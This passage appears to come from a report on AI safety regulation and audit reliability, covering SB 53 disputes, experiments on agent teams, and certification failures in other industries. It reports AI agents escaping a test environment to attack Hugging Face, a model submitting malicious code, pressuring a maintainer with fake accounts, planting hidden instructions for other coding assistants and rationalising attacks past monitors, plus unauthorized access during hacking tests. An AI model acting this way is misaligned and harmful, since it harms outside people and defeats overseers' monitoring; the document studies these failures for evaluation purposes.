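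OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. The company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed other remedies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that OpenAI should still track the risk even if society also needed to respond to it. A model can now pass every test under the Preparedness Framework without OpenAI assessing a risk that its own legal framework lists.

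### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first allegation against OpenAI. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

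OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies.

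OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start, but it published the clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model. A developer that interprets its own rule while applying it can turn a failure into a pass without changing the model or the test. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 no court or regulator had publicly ruled on the allegation.

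In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its governance framework to assigning every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the four categories, but had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the governance framework explained how its practices met specific legal requirements.

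That reply works better for cyber abilities than for loss of control. OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber abilities under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed in August that the company could not rule out a Critical level, and OpenAI later gave the model that rating. A reader could treat this assessment as a substitute for the missing cyber tier. Loss of control has no such substitute, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. OpenAI may have assessed loss of control privately, and whether SB 53 required it to publish the tier depends on exactly what it had committed to. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation.

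Outsiders made both allegations after comparing a company's documents with each other. A search in early December 2026 found no study from that year that systematically scores the developers' frameworks against the EU Code or the state laws, so it is unclear how common such mismatches are.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says hundreds of agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

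According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law's definitions help explain why. A loss of control is a reportable incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack on a company's servers can do serious damage without meeting either test. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had previously opposed.

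The California Attorney General investigated anyway. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored warning signs and failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the lawsuit shows that a developer could satisfy every requirement of SB 53 and still be sued under much older and more general laws.

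The attack also happened before release, when OpenAI had removed some safeguards to test what the models could do. A threshold that determines only which safeguards a released model needs would not have prevented it.

### The case for one common framework

Developers argue that one set of rules would be better than several overlapping ones. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would make every large developer do what the more careful ones already did, but it has long preferred a federal standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation in September. With one framework, engineers would not have to describe the same test in different terms for California, New York and the EU. Outsiders would also benefit. The Midas Project's second allegation would have been very unlikely to arise if OpenAI had followed a single document both in assessing its models and in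 reporting to the public.

The argument for a single standard is convincing for definitions, test records and reporting forms. It is weaker for the legal standard itself, because that standard could be low. ARI opposes making SB 53 the federal standard for this reason, and quotes Governor Newsom, who signed it, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). These thresholds are similar to SB 53's, but the word "imminent" could exclude a model whose danger depended on how someone used it a year later. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety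 first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

The following month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation that would go considerably further, including mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training. A pass under a common framework on those terms would mean more than one under SB 53, because someone other than the developer would have tested the model and could stop it. But if the single list of required tests omitted a danger, the omission would affect every developer.

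## Experiments and outside reviews: frontier safety results under changed conditions

Even a complete list of required tests would not show how well the results hold under other conditions. In 2026, several research groups kept a model the same and changed the test conditions, such as the number of attempts, the number of agents working together, or the wording of a question, and some of these changes reversed the result.

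### One attempt and many

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one AI model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 86% when scoring required consistency across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

Nobody could have calculated the second figure from the first, because two models with the same score on a single try can score differently when every try must be correct. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right each time it meets a question, independently of its earlier answers. It will be right five times in a row 86% of the time (0.97⁵) and ten times in a row 74% of the time. Another model that always fails the same three questions in 100 and passes the rest will score 97% however often the testers repeat the exam.

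The exam measures competence, not safety, and models probably fail less often in ordinary use because the exam's questions come from known errors. But the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time, a person who asks 20 times has a 46% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. This model could pass under a regime that measures the average refusal rate, but would fail under one that tests whether a persistent user can get an answer.

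A perfect score has a similar limit. If testers see no failures in 300 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, or thousands of failures in a few hundred thousand uses.

### From one agent to a team

An AI agent carries out tasks using tools, such as a code editor or a booking system. Developers usually test the safety of one agent working for one user, but companies increasingly run agents in teams.

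In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

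The team's manager divided the work into eight parts for eight coders, which could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they used, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. In a test set with 28 sepsis patients, that means 16 or 17 more missed cases. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

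A second task contradicts the suggestion in these figures that more capable models make worse teams. Agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and attract views, two goals that again conflicted. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An auditor therefore could not estimate a team's result by subtracting a standard amount from a single-agent result.

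Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Compared with single agents, teams less often ran the finished software on real data, less often noticed that it was missing sick patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. In a regression across all the models, controlling for these three behaviors reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, and another AI model labeled the behaviors from transcripts. On the recommender task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

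Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chats helped some models on the sepsis task, but having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to check the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the finished product and have the manager write a safety specification first. Even then, teams of Opus 4.6 agents stayed 8 points below the single agent on the recommender. All the models were from Anthropic, so the study does not measure the gaps for other companies' models. Anthropic also employs two of the researchers.

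### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams shared one assignment. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios and compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone.

In one set of scenarios, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic. An agent had to book each one before a deadline and find a new appointment for any routine patient it displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, a coordinator running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 93% of the time and a team only 57%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the rates were 97% and 93%, so an auditor who tested the team only under that condition would have found almost nothing wrong.

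In another set, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip together, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. Among team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of cases, but the message had reached that agent's working text in time in only 47% to 67%. The researchers then reran failed episodes, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of the episodes succeeded with the block, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

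Message timing is a property of the system that connects the agents, so no test of one agent alone could have exposed this fault.

Team size also mattered. Among GPT-5.6 Sol agents that shared a computing budget, the proportion that ever did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. A safety result for a small team may therefore not hold for a larger one running the same software.

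Teams sometimes did better. With three extra instructions, the clinic team running on Opus 5 succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for its coordinator. How well the remedies worked also depended on the setting. Appointing a lead agent helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to the group orders. Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create competition for resources, and most of the failures were missed appointments or ignored preferences, not the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks address. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a single-agent result may not hold for teams than it is of how much harm would follow.

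### Why tests of the parts do not certify the whole

Aircraft regulators have long required separate audits of how components work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes one condition for these audits, which is that the evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so a fault in the system needs a test of the system.

There are two reasons for this. First, small failure rates add up. If a system needs all eight of its parts to work at once, and each works 98% of the time, the system works only 85% of the time. Better testing of each part can reduce that problem. Second, some requirements apply only to the system as a whole. In the sepsis task, a coder could finish a module exactly as the manager had asked, and the assembled software could still send sick patients home. Similarly, the two hiring tools each had an impact ratio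 of 1.00, but together they had a ratio of 0.63.

Davis and colleagues looked for AI audits that account for integration. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed or described an approach to auditing without applying an existing one, and seven concerned hiring. The review also cites Rismani and colleagues, who found that 57% of measures for responsible AI assess the model and only 3% assess the full system. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed recent work on teams of agents, and it excluded technical standards from bodies such as ISO. The review is still good evidence that a buyer who sees the words "audited AI" should ask whether the auditor examined the model or the product.

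### A hacking test on the open internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

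In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used several fake accounts it had created to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the conduct.

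During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If the model had simply misunderstood its situation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident with simulated responses in place of the internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

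After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A real operator would also be more likely to put such an order in the main instructions than in a summary.

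In the replays, five of the six other models (all but Claude Opus 5.5) also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this mismatch depended on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all of them Anthropic's.

An auditor can therefore get opposite results from a questionnaire and a practical test of the same model. Mythos 5 would have passed an interview about whether it is acceptable to attack a stranger's software.

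Mythos 5's written reasoning also made its conduct harder to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often justified attacks with invalid inferences. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such files. All the invalid arguments they recorded favored the conclusion that the target was simulated. They report that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring software would probably not have flagged similar behavior, because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

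### What the test implies for the product as sold

A customer cannot use the rate of nine runs in 43 to estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack someone during ordinary work. AISI says the test conditions differ from commercial use, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Most customers do not ask a model to break into a network, and many would not give it unrestricted internet access.

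Claude Fable 5, the related model that Anthropic sells to the public, has classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous cyber activity. The July test did not include those classifiers, so it does not show that Fable 5 is unsafe. Mythos 5 itself is available only by invitation, for defensive security work, and iTnews reports that it ships without Fable 5's classifiers. Testing without them was therefore realistic for Mythos 5 customers, though those customers' tasks and permissions may differ from the test's.

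Testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI removes OpenAI's classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity, to see what the model attempts. Such a test measures the model's own behavior rather than the protection a customer gets from the whole product. If the model passed with the classifiers on, the result would not apply to a version sold without them.

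A test's stated conditions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because the company had not realized that some other transcripts also involved internet access. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. Before August, an auditor could have read an accurate report on everything Anthropic had searched without learning of the fourth incident.

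### The same pass for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
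| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Models sometimes recognize tests and behave differently in them, so these rates may not match real use, and the researchers could not say how much of the newer Claude models' improvement came from better alignment.

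Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score in the table, and a regime that counted only attacks would pass both. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm an attack would do. If an operator removed the obstacles, or a successor model were better at getting around them, there would be less reason to expect GPT-5.5's result to hold. OpenAI's next two models in the table attempted delivery in 7% and 32% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain the increase. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behavior.

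### A right conclusion on inadequate grounds

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR raised the same issue about an entire company's safety case. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

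These two judgments are compatible. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, three things have to happen:

chance of catastrophe = chance the model is able to cause it × chance it tries, if able × chance the safeguards fail, if it tries

Suppose the three chances are 1%, 20% and 50%. Multiplying them gives a risk of 0.1%, which a company might call low. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%, or 50 times as high. A company that had instead reduced the second and third chances to 1% and 10% would face a risk of 0.05% from the same new model. These hypothetical figures show why a verdict based on limited capability can become outdated the day a developer finishes training a stronger model, even if the report is only a month old.

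Limited capability is still a legitimate reason to call a model safe. It may be the best one available for a weak model, because it does not require trusting the model's intentions. Anthropic also did not rely on it alone. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues for eight claims, including the first, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it had. The report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic and METR therefore disagree less about the level of risk in July than about how much assurance the other claims could provide if the models became more capable.

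METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a method is nearly as likely to report a low risk when the true risk is high as when it is low, its likelihood ratio is close to one and the report is weak evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader told only that an outside reviewer agreed with Anthropic would not learn of these reservations.

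The reasons behind a conclusion matter when another regime uses it. "Low" could be an accurate entry in the risk summary that SB 53 requires. But a European official deciding whether the risks from a more capable successor are acceptable would need to know which of the three chances had made the earlier figure low, and would need new evidence if it was the first.

### Transfer between legal regimes

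Each of these studies changed something that can also differ between legal regimes, such as the measure, the object under test or the setting, and showed that this can be enough to change a result. None tested the same system under two regimes, and the researchers chose conditions likely to reveal failures, including conflicting goals, scarce resources and replays of a known attack. Their percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a developer that complies with California's law would fall short of the EU's.

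To estimate directly how often passing one regime's audit gives false assurance under another, researchers would have to assess the same developers and models under both sets of rules and count how many passed one and failed the other. There are few developers to study. Even if all twelve on METR's list of published safety policies passed under California's law and none failed under the EU's, the true failure rate among similar companies could be as high as 22%.

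## The record of certificates in other industries

Courts, official inquiries and outside researchers have established in detail how particular certificates misled people in industries older than AI. The best-documented cases are scandals, so they show how a certificate can fail but can't be used to estimate how often certificates fail.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to display on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal indicated that a site was trustworthy, using about half a million of the most visited websites. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed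 the programs each site offered and scanned them for spyware.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The likelihood ratio was about 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have become more suspicious of the site.

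Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, since dubious sites had reason to want a seal and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and collected its fees from the sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman estimates that none of its 28 members were untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, although he judged the early members by their later behavior.

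Sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and may also be more likely to buy a seal. But when Edelman compared only sites of that kind, those with the seal were still less trustworthy. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts could be true. TRUSTe set no limit on the number of emails a site could send, so a site could improve its privacy policy to TRUSTe's satisfaction and still send its users hundreds a week. Part of the gap therefore reflects a difference between what the seal covered and what visitors took it to mean.

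A competing seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. That is encouraging, but even if its members had been no better than other sites, there was about a 7% chance that three or fewer would be untrustworthy. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the program to new applicants.

Regulators eventually acted against TRUSTe. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted stricter reporting duties for its children's privacy program, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. Two years later, TRUSTe settled with New York's attorney general over the same program. According to the law firm Hunton, the state alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan most or all of 32 customers' websites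 for tracking software on children's pages. IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program* names Roblox and Hasbro as former users of the program whose sites broke the law. Neither settlement required anyone to repeat Edelman's comparison, which would be needed to find out whether enforcement made the seal more informative.

### Implants that nobody inspected

From 1998 to 2008, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland acted as notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Under the EU procedure PIP used, a notified body had to approve the manufacturer's quality system and the design described in its application before PIP could put a CE mark on its implants. In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had been filling them with substandard industrial silicone.

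Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times, announced every visit in advance, and never checked PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. But they had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to establish whether the certificate should stand. The Court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

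A patient could reasonably have thought the CE mark meant that someone independent had examined the implants. TÜV Rheinland had approved procedures and a design on paper, but the factory was using a different gel. A customer makes the same mistake by treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a test of a particular AI system.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had missed warning signs. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that an appeals court cleared the company, which argued that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and not the implants. France's highest court overturned that ruling, according to AP. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that in 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants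 it made. For example, a company that makes 100,000 implants of 300 grams each needs 30 tonnes of gel, so if it buys only 10 tonnes of approved gel, the other 20 must have come from somewhere else. A Paris court also found TÜV Rheinland negligent, according to AP's *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021). In a later judgment, the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)).

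The EU responded with stricter rules, which took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarizes an evaluation that found benefits for device safety and performance. The evaluation also found costs that were often disproportionate, fewer niche devices on the market, and gaps in clinical evidence that make it hard to show that the rules have met their safety aims.

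In the same document, the Commission proposes to loosen the rules. Certificates would no longer expire after five years at most, and notified bodies would make unannounced visits only "for-cause". The second change would revive part of a German appeals court's reasoning in favor of TÜV Rheinland, that announced visits were sufficient as long as nobody suspected anything, although an auditor who checks neither deliveries nor devices has few ways to become suspicious.

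Al-Faruque (2026), in *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*, reports that the notified bodies' association warned that oversight would fall below its pre-reform level. The association's members earn their income from audits, and some fear bankruptcy. But BEUC (2026), a consumer organization without that financial interest, also opposes the for-cause condition. According to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several national governments are wary of the changes' combined effect. The European Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

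### Cars that were clean in the laboratory

Between 2000 and 2009, the EU lowered its limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) from new diesel cars from 0.50 to 0.18 grams per kilometer. But *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018), by the clean transport research group ICCT, found almost no reduction in NOx between diesel cars built to the Euro 2 standard of the 1990s and those built to Euro 5. It used roadside instruments to measure the exhaust of passing cars.

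According to the ICCT (2016), manufacturers then had to provide only a laboratory test as evidence of compliance. Every car followed the same sequence of speeds, so engineers could tune an engine to that sequence. Some manufacturers also installed defeat devices, which detected the test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesels with portable instruments and recorded NOx emissions of up to 35 times the American limit. The scandal broke the following year. According to the JRC, a European Parliament inquiry blamed both the weak test and weak enforcement.

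Since September 2017, new models sold in the EU have also had to pass a test on the road. For *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (2025), Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues drove behind cars in Slovenia in 2011, 2017 and 2023 and measured the extra NOx and carbon dioxide in the air. They used these measurements to calculate each car's NOx emissions per kilogram of fuel. The median was 86% lower for diesel cars approved with the road test than for the last generation approved without it.

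This is unusually good evidence that a reform worked, because the two groups of cars faced the same legal limit but different tests. Better exhaust technology and fear of another scandal probably helped too. Each chase lasted only about 90 seconds, and the 2023 sample had 256 vehicles of all kinds, but roadside measurements elsewhere in Europe also show a large drop. A review from TU Dresden (2025) calls the change "both overdue and very successful".

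The new test did not cover cars already sold. Among all the diesel cars that Ježek Brecelj and colleagues followed, new and old, median emissions fell only from 12.6 to 8.9 grams per kilogram of fuel between 2017 and 2023. The EU AI Act's exemption for hiring tools already on the market could similarly leave older products in use. Some car owners also fit devices that send false signals to the emission controls, to save on maintenance. The Dresden review therefore argues for monitoring cars in use as well as testing new models.

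### Regulators that relied on one another

Aviation regulators rarely repeat each other's work in full. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing design, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates that decision, examining selected points itself. For the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and other regulators accepted it largely because of that decision.

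The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA's specialists did not learn of the change. False sensor readings set off MCAS before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

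The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the certification and found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted. The foreign approvals added little protection against this omission because they relied on the same work, much as several employers' New York audits contained the same figures.

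Regulators in China and Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. EASA did its own review and test flights, and cleared the redesigned aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. It allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that the FAA's procedures left on. It also said it would examine American designs in more depth in future. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over company employees who certify on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

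No 737 MAX crashed because of MCAS in the four years after the FAA lifted its grounding order, which is good evidence that the redesign worked. It is much weaker evidence that the new way of certifying aircraft works, since fatal accidents are so rare that a flawed design could fly for years without one. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a production fault that a better design review would not have found.

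In data protection, a certificate could be accurate and still fail to secure what European law required. Companies that sent personal data from the EU to the United States could certify themselves under the Safe Harbor scheme, and TRUSTe's seals vouched for their compliance, according to the FTC. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the decision accepting Safe Harbor in 2015. The scheme bound companies but not American intelligence agencies, and US national-security law overrode it, so a company could keep all its promises and still be unable to protect the data. In 2020, the Court struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no adequate remedy. The United States then added limits on surveillance and created a new review court. A third scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has applied since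 July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed the next month to the Court of Justice, which has the final word on whether the American changes are sufficient.

### Where mutual acceptance works

Chemical regulators have relied on foreign tests for decades with much better results. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. If a Japanese laboratory has tested a pesticide on fish by these methods, a French regulator cannot demand a repeat just because the work was done abroad. Brazil, India, South Africa and several other countries outside the OECD have joined the system. In 2019, the OECD estimated that the system saves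 governments and industry more than €309 million a year. Avoiding duplicate tests also reduces the number of animals used.

Three features make this reliance safer than the aviation regulators' reliance on the FAA. The guidelines specify each test in detail, so a result from Japan means the same thing in France. National inspectors check laboratories and audit individual studies, and teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors. Most importantly, countries accept the data but draw their own conclusions, so France can ban a pesticide that Japan allows even if both use the same fish study.

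The system can still give false assurance. Good laboratory practice governs how a laboratory plans, performs and records a study, so a study can comply and still test for the wrong harm. Researchers who study bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, have objected that regulators gave industry studies extra weight for following good laboratory practice, even when academic studies had used more sensitive methods. The OECD's figure measures money saved, so it is not evidence that chemicals became safer.

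### How well the comparison fits AI

A car model or an implant design stays much the same for years, so one certificate can describe thousands of near-identical products, whereas AI vendors update their models far more often. According to the JRC, the European Commission began working on stricter road-based tests in 2007, ten years before new cars had to pass one. If a regulator took that long to develop a test for AI, the systems it was designed for would probably no longer be in use. Fast updates also have an advantage, because a vendor can correct software for all its customers within days, whereas PIP's patients needed surgery.

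Harm from AI is often harder to measure than vehicle emissions. NOx has a unit and a legal limit, and a researcher can measure it from a car driving behind. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects usually receives the same short email as every other rejected applicant, and the records that would reveal a pattern belong to employers and vendors. Mutual acceptance of data would be harder for the same reason. The OECD's system depends on standard tests that give similar results in different laboratories, but recent experiments with AI agents produced opposite results when the wording of a question changed.

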